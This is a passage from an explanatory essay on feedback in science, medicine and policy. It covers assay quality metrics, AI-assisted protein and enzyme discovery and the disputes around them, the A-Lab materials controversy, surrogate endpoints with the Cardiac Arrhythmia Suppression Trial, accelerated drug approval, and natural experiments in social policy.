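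*Facile high-throughput forward chemical genetic screening* follows a convention that rates an assay as excellent if its quality score is above 0.5, acceptable if it is above 0, and unacceptable if it is below 0. Laboratories apply this convention flexibly. *High TNF and NF-κB Pathway Dependency Are Associated with AZD5582 Sensitivity*, a study of cancer cells, required a score of only 0.3 for each plate.

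Z′ is itself an estimate. *A small-molecule Skp1 inhibitor elicits cell death by p53-dependent mechanism* reports a Z′ of 0.73 from four measurements of the controls. A standard deviation estimated from four measurements is typically off by about 40%. If the standard deviations of the positive and negative controls were both that much too low, the true Z′ would be about 0.55. This assay would still count as excellent, but one with a reported Z′ of 0.65 and the same error would not. Before a large screen, Harvard Medical School's *Data Analysis/Informatics* calls for several independent experiments, each with at least one full 384-well plate, half positive controls and half negative.

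An assay with a high Z′ can still miss weak hits, because the positive control used to calculate Z′ usually has a strong effect. Z′ also does not measure whether the signal is related to a disease. The *Assay Guidance Manual* treats biological relevance as a separate matter, to be established alongside robustness.

### From library to lead

Rottmann and colleagues (2010), in *Spiroindolones, a Potent Compound Class for the Treatment of Malaria*, describe a screen that produced a drug candidate.

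| Stage | Compounds | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Library | About 12,000 | Natural products and compounds resembling them |
| First hits | 275 | Stop malaria parasites from growing, at a low concentration |
| Confirmed hits | 17 | Also work on drug-resistant parasites and largely spare mammalian cells |
| Lead | 1 | Behave well enough in the body to be worth improving |

About one compound in 700 became a confirmed hit. Chemists then made about 200 variants of the lead compound, and a single dose of the best one cured infected mice. That variant later entered human trials as cipargamin.

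*Drugs for bad bugs* (Payne and colleagues, 2007) reports that GlaxoSmithKline ran 70 screens for new antibiotics between 1995 and 2001 and obtained five leads. Most of these screens tested compounds against an isolated bacterial protein. A compound could block the protein well and still fail to kill bacteria, often because it could not get inside them.

AI systems can design promising candidates so that a laboratory has fewer to test. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* described how Claude designed binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, designing binders has historically taken protein engineers months per target. In one set-up, two Claude models had 48 hours to design binders for all the targets at once, with up to 12,500 hours of computing on Nvidia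 H100 chips. If renting a chip costs $3 an hour, the computing would cost at most $37,500. Making the proteins and measuring whether they bind takes extra time and money.

Adaptyv Bio, the company that tested the designs, concluded that Claude had matched or surpassed expert designers at using openly available design tools. Anthropic had included two targets from Adaptyv's latest competitions so that Claude could not just recall earlier successes. Adaptyv also pointed out that designing good binders is still a long way from curing diseases.

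### The A-Lab dispute

In some automated laboratories, software also interprets the results. The best-known example is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that the A-Lab made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted. It tried 355 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day.

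For each recipe, robots mixed powders, heated them in a furnace, ground up the product and exposed it to X-rays. Crystals scatter X-rays in a pattern of peaks that depends on how their atoms are arranged. Software compared the sample's pattern with calculated patterns, including one for the target's predicted structure, and estimated each substance's share of the sample. The A-Lab counted a target as made if it accounted for more than half of the sample. Otherwise, the system could try another recipe.

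Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, publicly questioned the results within days. Palgrave, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and their colleagues then checked the diffraction data for each product. They concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Some of the calculated patterns fitted the measurements poorly, and some of the compounds were already known.

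The most common problem was disorder. A predicted material might contain two metals, each in its own fixed positions in the crystal. In a real sample, similar metals often share positions at random, and the result may be a mixture chemists have known for decades. The ordered and disordered versions can produce nearly identical main peaks. The ordered version also produces extra peaks, which may be weak, but if they are missing there is little reason to think the metals are ordered. The critics judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds.

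Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, acknowledged in December 2023 that a person could analyse the diffraction patterns better than the software had. He argued that the purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This is a fair defence of the robotics, since running 355 recipes in 17 days is impressive regardless of what the powders contained, but it does not support the claim of 41 new materials, which depended on the software's analysis.

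More experiments would not have revealed the mistake, because software that misidentifies a disordered mixture as the ordered target once will probably do so again with the next batch. An overseer would have learned more by asking an experienced crystallographer to check a few of the 41 patterns before accepting the total.

### A repeat pattern in viral DNA

In September 2026, Anthropic reported a discovery that was quick to make but will take much longer to understand. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. About 950 Claude agents searched a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent planned and carried out each task, and a second reviewed the work. In 21.5 hours, the agents collected about 200,000 enzyme clusters,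 scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and sent 19 reports to human reviewers.

One report concerned viruses that infect bacteria. An AI agent reading the DNA next to an unusual enzyme found a series of repeats, counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues named the system ART in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. ART consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and an array of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. Its layout resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

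By mid-October, the evidence for the various claims about ART differed greatly:

| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The repeats and the partner gene lie beside the enzyme's gene | Anyone can confirm this from the DNA sequence |
| The virus copies the array into distinct short RNAs | Confirmed: in one virus they made up as much as 8% of its RNA 15 minutes after infection |
| The enzyme is active and works on these RNAs | Not shown |
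| ART does something useful for the virus | Unknown |
| ART can edit genes | No evidence |
| Nobody had noticed the pattern before | Disputed |

The dispute began when Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), Mestre came across them in 2022, and his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons" after the unusually large viruses that carry them. He said the team had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published its findings, but it had shared unpublished information with Claude while using Claude to write code and draft manuscripts.

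Mestre told CNN that the two discoveries were "essentially the same finding". Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and said he could not prove that it had. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them.

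These statements can all be true. A literature search cannot find unpublished results, so the agent's search could not establish that the pattern was new to science. Outsiders cannot yet compare the two sets of findings. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to the technical paper, the search ran without human intervention, but the authors directed the later analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code.

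Several biologists objected more to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarises a widely shared post by one of them, which argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The history of CRISPR partly supports this. Researchers described its repeats in 1987, showed in 2007 that the system protects bacteria from viruses, and showed in 2012 that they could program it to cut chosen DNA. But somebody had to notice the repeats first, and Yoon and colleagues argue that expert inspection has become a bottleneck because databases grow faster than people can examine them.

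Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) also introduced a laboratory where human scientists can test such leads. When Anthropic posted the preprint on 11 October, ART's function was still unknown. Agents can search the database again in a day, but to learn what ART does, scientists will probably have to remove or alter its parts and see what changes in infected bacteria.

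### From the dish to the patient

A compound that kills cancer cells in a dish is in direct contact with them. In a patient, the gut may not absorb it, the liver may break it down, or it may damage other organs before enough of it reaches the tumour. It may also hit its target and still leave the disease unchanged, because the target matters less than researchers thought.

Drugs that enter human trials have already passed many laboratory and animal tests, and most still fail. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a US industry association, and its partners calculated these rates for 2011 to 2020 in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021):

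| Stage | Share that move on |
|---|---|
| Phase I, mainly safety | 52.0% |
| Phase II, first evidence of benefit in patients | 28.9% |
| Phase III, larger trials | 57.8% |
| Regulator's decision | 90.6% |

Multiplying the four rates gives an overall success rate of 7.9%, or about one drug in 13. The drugs that succeeded took 10.5 years on average from phase I to approval. The lowest rate is in phase II, where researchers usually first find out whether a drug helps patients. Some companies drop drugs for commercial reasons, so the figures somewhat overstate how often drugs fail for scientific reasons.

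AI-designed drugs have done well in early trials. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) reports that 21 of the 24 drugs that had completed phase I by the end of 2023 succeeded, as did four of ten in phase II. If these drugs passed later stages at the usual rates, about 18% would be approved, more than twice the share for drugs in general.

The phase I result is hard to explain by luck, and it suggests that AI helps chemists find molecules that people tolerate well. The phase II result is much weaker evidence, because if ten drugs each had the ordinary 28.9% chance of success, four or more would succeed about a third of the time. It therefore doesn't show whether AI is any better at choosing molecules that help patients.

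### The five measures

- Delay: minutes for a diffraction pattern and a few days for many cell assays. Working out what a new biological system does can take years, and approval of a drug takes about a decade from the first human trial.
- Cost: low for each candidate, since one plate holds hundreds. Equipment, follow-up experiments and expert interpretation cost much more.
- Error: replicates and controls reduce random errors. Systematic errors can survive any number of repeats, as the A-Lab's reported successes showed.
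- Repeatability: high, because a laboratory can test the same compound thousands of times. Living cells do vary from batch to batch.
- Coverage: narrow. An assay tests one effect under artificial conditions, and only about 8% of the drugs that go on to human trials win approval.

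## Medicine: clinical trials and early substitutes for late outcomes

Most drugs that pass laboratory tests fail in patients, so regulators ask for evidence from trials in people before they approve a drug. People are harder to compare than laboratory samples because they differ in age, habits and wealth, and their illnesses come and go. Nobody can be observed over the same ten years both with and without a drug.

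### How a randomized trial isolates an effect

In a randomized trial, researchers assign the treatment at random. Suppose 1,000 people join a trial of the bison-and-broccoli diet, and 300 of them are runners. If a computer picks 500 people at random for the diet, about 150 of them will be runners, and 19 times out of 20 the number will be between about 135 and 165. The rest of the runners will be in the other group, so running can explain only a small difference in health between the two groups. This is also true of genes, income and causes that nobody has thought of, because the computer's choice is unrelated to all of them.

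Randomization therefore turns confounding into noise, which the usual significance test already allows for.

Bias can still arise after patients are assigned to groups. Patients who know they are taking a new drug may report feeling better, so in a double-blind trial the comparison group takes an identical-looking placebo, and neither patients nor doctors know who is taking which. Some patients also stop taking their pills. Researchers normally keep them in their original group for the analysis, because people who follow instructions differ from people who don't. In the Coronary Drug Project, a heart trial of the 1960s and 1970s, about 15% of the men who took most of their placebo pills died within five years, compared with 28% of those who took fewer, a difference the inactive pills could not explain.

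### Why trials take years

A trial that counts deaths has to recruit patients and then wait until enough of them have died. With two equal groups, the 5% level and 80% power, the required number of deaths is about

D = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln h)²,

where h is the hazard ratio, the death rate with the treatment divided by the death rate without it. Detecting a treatment that cuts the death rate by a quarter (h = 0.75) takes about 380 deaths. If 10% of untreated patients die each year, a trial with 4,400 patients reaches that number in about a year, and one with 1,000 patients takes about five. The larger trial waits less, but its organisers may spend years finding the patients.

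Researchers can look at a trial's results partway through and stop if the answer is already clear. But each extra look raises the chance of a false positive. With five looks at the 5% level, a worthless treatment has about a 14% chance of showing a significant result at least once, so planners set stricter thresholds for the early looks. In cancer trials, an early look often comes before there have been enough events to decide anything, according to *Dual‐Criterion Approach Incorporating Historical Information to Seek Accelerated Approval*.

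The 10.5 years that the Biotechnology Innovation Organization measured from phase I to approval include the gaps between trials. They break down roughly as follows, although sizes and costs vary a great deal between diseases:

| Stage | Usual number of people | Average time | Rough cost of one trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20 to 100 | 2.3 years | A few million dollars |
| Phase II | Up to a few hundred | 3.6 years | $10 million to $20 million |
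| Phase III | Several hundred to several thousand | 3.3 years | Tens of millions of dollars, and hundreds of millions for the largest |
| Regulator's review | None | 1.3 years | No trial |

### Surrogates and Prentice's criterion

A surrogate is an early measurement that researchers use in place of a late outcome, such as blood pressure in place of strokes or tumour size in place of survival. A drug can shrink a tumour within weeks, while a difference in survival may take years to appear.

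A surrogate must not only accompany the outcome but also predict how it changes after treatment, as Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) stress in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*. The biostatistician Ross Prentice turned this requirement into a definition in 1989. Under his definition, which *Informed decision‐making* quotes, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome.

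*Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists Prentice's four conditions. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. Then Z must affect T, Z must affect S, T must depend on S, and

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The equation means that once we know the value of a patient's surrogate, learning whether the patient received the treatment does not change our forecast of the outcome. In causal terms, the treatment should affect the outcome only through the surrogate.

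Here is an invented example of a drug that breaks this rule. Among untreated heart patients, 10% of those with frequent extra heartbeats die within a year, compared with 5% of those without them. A drug stops the extra beats in most patients, but it also disturbs the heart in another way, which adds 5 percentage points to the risk of death for everyone who takes it.

| | 1,000 untreated patients | 1,000 treated patients |
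|---|---|---|
| Patients with extra beats | 800 | 200 |
| Deaths among them | 80 (10%) | 30 (15%) |
| Patients without extra beats | 200 | 800 |
| Deaths among them | 10 (5%) | 80 (10%) |
| All deaths | 90 | 110 |

A doctor who relied on the surrogate would expect deaths to fall from 90 to 60, but they rise to 110. In the table, Prentice's equation fails among patients with no extra beats, where the treated patients die twice as often as the untreated ones.

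A surrogate can also mislead when the drug does no harm. Suppose scarred heart muscle causes both the extra beats and the deaths, and the beats are harmless. Then a drug that stops the beats leaves the scars, and 90 people still die. Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for the more alarming case in which the surrogate improves and the outcome gets worse. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* warns that data can satisfy Prentice's conditions without showing a causal link, because Prentice's model leaves out common causes such as the scars.

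*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's standard very high and probably unrealistic. It is also hard to test. The bottom rows of the table come from counting deaths, so researchers can check the equation only after a trial has run long enough to make the surrogate unnecessary. A surrogate that passes for one drug may also fail for another with a different side effect. Researchers therefore often compare many finished trials to see whether the treatments that changed the surrogate most also changed the outcome most. In a related approach, economists combine several surrogates to predict the late effects of a policy.

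### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The invented drug resembles some real ones. People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppress these beats. It seemed obvious that they would also save lives, and according to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, doctors prescribed drugs of this class without verified evidence that they reduced sudden death. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* says the existing trials had tested only whether the drugs reduced arrhythmias (abnormal heart rhythms). The first systematic review of those trials, in 1983, found no evidence that the drugs reduced deaths.

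*Outcome based subgroup analysis* reexamines an early trial of lorcainide, a similar drug. Nine of the 48 patients on lorcainide died within six weeks, compared with one of the 47 on placebo. Among the patients whom the researchers could still examine in week six, 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. This comparison necessarily left out everyone who had died. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was effective against arrhythmia and that the study had not been designed to test survival. They ran the trial in 1980 but did not publish it until 1993, too late to warn anyone. *Testing Treatments* reports that some other trials also suggested the drugs were lethal, but their results were never published, for commercial reasons.

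The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute tested the assumption directly in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* reproduces the registry entry. A pilot study of 500 patients from 1982 to 1986 showed that a trial was feasible, but it was too small to measure deaths. The full trial began enrolling in June 1987 at 27 centres, with a target of 4,400 patients. Participants had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none.

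Every patient first tried the drugs and went on to the randomized part only if the drugs suppressed their extra heartbeats. The surrogate had therefore already improved in every patient the trial compared. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 patients had joined and 1,727 of them had passed this first stage. Of those, 1,455 were randomly assigned to encainide, flecainide or a matching placebo, and 272 to a third drug, moricizine, or its placebo.

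In April 1989 the organisers stopped the encainide and flecainide part, after patients had been in it for ten months on average. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the figures behind that decision, and the final analysis added a few more patients and deaths:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the preliminary analysis | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
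| All deaths | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Patients in the final analysis | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs killed about one extra patient for every 21 who took them for ten months. The researchers could not say how.

A death rate of 7.7% in ten months would have looked normal to doctors who saw only treated patients, because the registry entry lists the usual rate in the year after a heart attack as 8% to 15%. The harm became visible only because the death rate was less than half as high in a comparable group without the drug.

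The trial continued with moricizine until August 1991, when testing of that drug was also stopped. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports excess deaths in the first 14 days of treatment. In the long-term phase, there were 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce.

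*Testing Treatments* cites an estimate that such drugs caused tens of thousands of premature deaths a year in the United States at the peak of their use in the late 1980s. Any such estimate is rough, because it depends on how closely ordinary patients resembled those in the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have also applied the trial's result too broadly, extending it to heart conditions the trial did not study, without direct evidence of harm.

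### Hormone replacement therapy

Doctors misjudged the rhythm drugs because they trusted a surrogate outcome. For hormone replacement therapy, they had studies of the outcome itself, but the women in those studies had not been randomly assigned their treatment.

Heart disease becomes more common in women after menopause, when oestrogen levels fall. Women had taken hormones for hot flushes since the 1940s, and by the 1990s many doctors also prescribed them to protect the heart. In the Nurses' Health Study, a long-running study of American nurses, those who took hormones were less likely to die of heart disease. *Cardiovascular Disease in Women and the Role of Hormone Replacement Therapy* links that finding to an increase in prescriptions, to more than 90 million a year. Early physical signs also suggested a benefit. *The multisystem impact of perimenopausal hormonal fluctuations on chronic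 disease risk* cites studies in which oestrogen reduced both the narrowing of blood vessels and the rise in blood pressure under stress.

But women who choose a preventive treatment may also exercise more, smoke less and see a doctor more often, just as the dieters also took up running. *Estrogen, menopause, and Alzheimer's disease* lists this healthy-user bias among the weaknesses of similar studies that linked hormones to less dementia.

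The Women's Health Initiative, a randomized trial that began in 1993, compared hormones with placebo. One part, with 16,608 women, tested oestrogen combined with a progestin, a hormone that protects the womb from cancer. The other tested oestrogen alone. The organisers stopped the combined part in July 2002, after 5.2 years on average. For every 10,000 women taking the combination for a year, there were about seven more cases of coronary heart disease, eight more strokes and eight more invasive breast cancers than on placebo, but five fewer hip fractures. The part with oestrogen alone ran until 2004. According to *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, it showed no significant increase in coronary heart disease, and overall the hormones did not change the number of deaths.

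No doctor could have noticed these effects in daily practice. A doctor with 500 patients on the combination would see one extra case of coronary heart disease about every three years. *Overview of Aging, Skin Health, Estrogen, Menopause and HRT* reports that use of the therapy fell dramatically around the world after the results appeared.

Researchers then disagreed about which women the results applied to. The women on the combination had started it ten years after menopause on average, and many researchers now suspect that timing matters. They propose that oestrogen helps healthy arteries but harms arteries that already contain fatty deposits. *The impact of hormone replacement therapy on cardiovascular health in postmenopausal women* reports that among women in the trial who started within ten years of menopause or before 60, the hazard ratio for coronary heart disease was 0.76 on the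 combination (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 1.16) and 0.59 on oestrogen alone (0.38 to 0.90). Women who started more than 20 years after menopause, or at 70 or older, had a higher risk on hormones than on placebo.

This evidence is suggestive but has gaps. Researchers divided the women by age and timing after the trial, and with enough divisions some group will appear to benefit by chance. The first interval also includes no effect. A later trial called ELITE found that oestrogen slowed artery disease only in women who started early, but artery disease is itself a surrogate for heart attacks. A Danish trial found fewer cardiovascular events and deaths over 16 years among women who started soon after menopause, though it had only about 1,000 participants. By contrast, the 2015 Cochrane review, which pooled the randomized trials, found little benefit for the heart and more strokes and blood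 clots.

A new trial could settle the question, but it would have to be very large. Researchers would need about 380 cases of coronary heart disease to detect a reduction of a quarter. If two in every 1,000 women in their early fifties develop the disease each year, that would mean following 20,000 women for about eleven years. For now, guidelines allow the therapy for hot flushes in women under 60 or within ten years of menopause, and generally advise older women not to start it to prevent disease.

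### How often trials overturn accepted practice

Both of these treatments were in wide use before anyone ran a large trial. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, looked for other cases. They define a medical reversal as a practice that randomized trials have found to be no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. They reviewed 3,017 randomized trials from three leading journals, most of them published between 2003 and 2017, and excluded the 1,373 that tested new practices. Of the remaining trials, 415 had negative results. They then searched for systematic reviews that contradicted these results and dropped 19 trials, which left 396 reversals.

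That is 13% of all the trials, the figure people usually quote. Among the 1,644 trials of established practices, 24% were reversals. This is the better figure because a trial of a new practice cannot overturn an accepted one. For cancer journals, the counts in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* give 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13%.

Neither percentage measures the share of all medical practice that is useless, because researchers tend to test practices they already doubt and leading journals like surprising results. The label "reversal" is also sometimes too strong. One of the 396 is a trial of yearly mammograms for women in their forties, which followed 160,921 women for almost 11 years. Breast cancer deaths were 17% lower in the screened group, with a confidence interval from 34% lower to 4% higher. That result is not statistically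 significant, but it doesn't show that screening does nothing. Other reversals are clearer. Thigh-length compression stockings, which guidelines recommended after a stroke, left the rate of blood clots at about 10% and raised the rate of adverse events from 1% to 5%. Systematic reviews confirmed only 53% of the 396 reversals, and most of the rest had an inconclusive review or none.

### Drugs approved on surrogates

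The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts a surrogate for full approval if it is known to predict benefit. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* explains that a surrogate that is only reasonably likely to predict benefit can support accelerated approval. This pathway, which dates from 1992, is for serious conditions with few other treatments. The company may sell the drug at once but must run confirmatory trials, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if they fail.

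More than 80% of accelerated approvals between 2010 and 2020 were for cancer drugs. Many were based on single-arm trials, in which every patient gets the drug and researchers count how many tumours shrink. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) argues in defence of this design that advanced tumours rarely shrink by themselves, so the drug probably caused the shrinkage even though there was no comparison group. But shrinkage does not show whether patients live longer. Of 161 US approvals based on such trials up to August 2025, the FDA had converted 71 to regular approval, 23 had been withdrawn, and 67 were still waiting for confirmation.

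The FDA can convert an accelerated approval to regular approval without evidence that the drug extends life, because many confirmatory trials also use surrogates. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, checked survival directly for 90 accelerated approvals granted from 2012 to 2020. By November 2024, 27 had been shown to extend survival, 30 had not, and the effect of the other 33 was unknown. Of the 51 that the FDA had converted, only 25 had evidence of longer survival.

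Longer follow-up seems to reveal few additional survival benefits. In *Assessing outcomes emerging after conversion to regular approval for cancer drug indications*, Tibau, Romano and colleagues (2025) studied 77 cancer drug approvals that had been converted to regular approval. Twenty-five had shown a survival benefit by the time of conversion, and only seven more did over about the next five years. These counts may understate the benefit somewhat. A trial can be too small to detect a modest gain, and patients in the comparison group often get the new drug once their cancer advances, which narrows the difference in survival. A drug can also improve quality of life without extending it, though Tibau and colleagues found evidence of that in only 13 trials.

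An early approval can make the later check harder to carry out. Once doctors can prescribe a drug, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might not get it. The company is already earning money from the drug and may be in no hurry to finish the trial. In 2022, US government inspectors looked at 104 approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials and found that the trials for 35 of them were behind schedule. Congress responded that year by letting the FDA require that these trials be under way at the time of approval, and by speeding up the withdrawal of approvals. But Hilzenrath (2026) reports in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that many FDA-ordered studies of drugs and devices are still late.

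Many drugs also get regular approval based on a surrogate from the start, with no duty to confirm the benefit. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study of 385 US cancer drug approvals. Between 2006–2010 and 2021–2025, the share of approvals whose main measure was tumour response rose from 10% to 42.6%, while the share based on survival fell from 40% to 18.7%.

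### Surrogates that held up

The FDA created accelerated approval because of AIDS, and one of the most successful surrogates is HIV viral load, the amount of virus in the blood. In 1997 the ACTG 320 trial compared two older drugs with the same two plus a new one, indinavir, in 1,156 patients with advanced infection. Adding indinavir lowered viral load much further. Over about nine months, 6% of the patients who took it developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of the others.

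Viral load works well because the virus itself does most of the damage and the drugs stop it from multiplying, which comes close to meeting Prentice's condition. Counts of CD4 immune cells worked less well in the same disease. In the Concorde trial, early treatment with the drug zidovudine raised CD4 counts but did not improve survival over three years.

Deaths from HIV in the United States fell by almost half between 1996 and 1997, as doctors began to prescribe three-drug combinations. Tens of thousands of Americans had been dying of the disease each year, and the combinations would have arrived later if the FDA had insisted on several years of survival data for each drug.

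LDL cholesterol is another surrogate with strong support. Many trials have shown that lowering it reduces heart attacks, and the FDA accepts it as a basis for full approval. But Pfizer's drug torcetrapib lowered LDL by about a quarter, and the company still stopped a large trial of it in 2006 because more patients were dying on the drug than in the control group. Even when a new drug improves a well-supported surrogate, an overseer still has to check the drug's other effects.

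Early approval of cancer drugs has also saved years of life. Imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia, reached patients through the accelerated pathway. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each. Naci and colleagues estimate a gain of 76,164 years among 178,708 patients in Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, at an added cost of $20.1 billion.

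The gains are very uneven, however. Three of the 90 approvals in that analysis, all for melanoma or lung cancer, produced 68% of the added years. Four approvals shortened lives, according to the same estimates, and 48% of the patients took drugs for uses that showed no survival benefit. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is more positive, reporting better outcomes than with existing treatments for most of the drugs studied. Three of the four researchers work for the drug company Genentech, and they compared patients in ordinary care, where doctors do not assign treatments at random.

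A regulator would do best to speed up approval of the few very good drugs and wait for evidence on the others, but it has to decide before knowing which is which. The size of the early effect is a partial guide, and the companies, insurers and patient groups whom Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed named a big effect on the surrogate as a sign that a drug would later win full approval. This fits the example of the extra heartbeats, because the more good a drug does through the surrogate, the more harm it would have to do in other ways to cancel it out. The rhythm drugs are a reason for caution, though, since they had a very large effect on a surrogate that turned out not to matter enough.

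### The five measures

- Delay: weeks or months for many surrogates, and one to five years or more for a trial that counts deaths or heart attacks. Trials of prevention in healthy people can take over a decade.
- Cost: from a few million dollars for a small early trial to hundreds of millions for the largest. Patients bear risks as well, both those who take a harmful drug and those who wait for a good one.
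- Error: low for a large, well-run randomized trial, which removes most confounding. Surrogates are much less reliable. Of the 57 accelerated cancer approvals with known survival results, 30 had shown no benefit.
- Repeatability: possible but slow and expensive, and researchers cannot ethically repeat a trial that has shown serious harm. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that since 2017 the most common number of studies behind a new US drug has been one.
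- Coverage: the outcomes that researchers chose to measure, over the length of the trial, in the kind of patients who took part. Other ages, other conditions and later effects need further evidence.

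## Economic and social policy: effects that arrive late and mixed with other causes

Governments sometimes run randomized trials too, but most of their decisions apply to everybody at once. If a parliament raises the retirement age for a whole country, researchers have no group still under the old rules to compare with.

### Why a policy's effect is hard to see

Suppose a job-training scheme starts when unemployment is 8%, and two years later unemployment is 6%. The scheme's effect is the difference between 6% and what the rate would have been without it, but nobody can observe that second rate. If a boom abroad would have brought unemployment down to 5.5% anyway, the scheme raised it by half a percentage point.

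Governments also tend to change several policies at once. A new finance minister may launch the training scheme, cut payroll taxes and tighten unemployment benefits in one budget, and the unemployment rate then reflects all three.

People then adapt to the new rules. If the pension bill passes, some workers will save more, some will apply for disability benefits, and some will retire before the law takes effect. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that forecasts based on past behaviour can fail because that behaviour depended partly on the old policy.

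Many effects are also slow. A primary-school reform can raise pupils' earnings only once they start work, ten or fifteen years later, and by then a recession or a new technology may have changed their earnings more than the reform did.

### Lotteries and natural experiments

A programme with more applicants than places can choose among them by lottery, and the losers' outcomes then show roughly what would have happened to the winners without the programme. This assumes that the programme does not affect the losers. If 100 trainees take jobs that 100 other applicants would otherwise have got, the trial will show a large benefit although total employment has not changed.

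In a natural experiment, researchers compare similar people who were treated differently because of an event or rule outside the researchers' control. Many American states fund pre-kindergarten, a school year for four-year-olds, and admit children by date of birth. Children born just before the cutoff have finished the year when those born just after it are starting, so researchers can test both groups on the same day and adjust for age. *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) reports that nearly all such studies have found that pre-kindergarten improves early reading, language and mathematics. The comparison is valid only if nothing else relevant changes at the cutoff. It also works only briefly, because a year later the younger children have attended too.

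Chicago provided a longer-term comparison when it demolished some of its public housing and gave the residents vouchers to rent elsewhere. *Moved to Opportunity* (Chyn, 2018) compared the displaced children with children in nearby buildings that stayed up. As young adults, the displaced children were more likely to have a job, earned more and had fewer arrests for violent crime. The comparison depends on how the city chose the buildings, because the two groups of children would have differed from the start if it had demolished the most dangerous ones first.

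When only whole regions differ, researchers often compare changes. Suppose unemployment in a neighbouring region without the training scheme fell from 9% to 7.5% over the same two years. The estimated effect is then

(6 − 8) − (7.5 − 9) = −0.5 percentage points.

This assumes that both regions would have changed by the same amount without the scheme. Durkin and colleagues doubt a similar assumption in studies that compare counties or states by how much they expanded pre-kindergarten, because places that expand it may also be improving their schools in other ways.

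### Moving to Opportunity

Between 1994 and 1998, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development enrolled 4,604 families in a trial called Moving to Opportunity. The families had children and lived in public housing in very poor parts of Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York, where at least 40% of residents were below the poverty line. A lottery divided them into three groups:

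- The experimental group received a rent voucher that for the first year was valid only in neighbourhoods with a poverty rate below 10%, along with help in finding a home.
- The second group received an ordinary voucher, known as Section 8, that they could use anywhere.
- The control group received no voucher but could stay in public housing.

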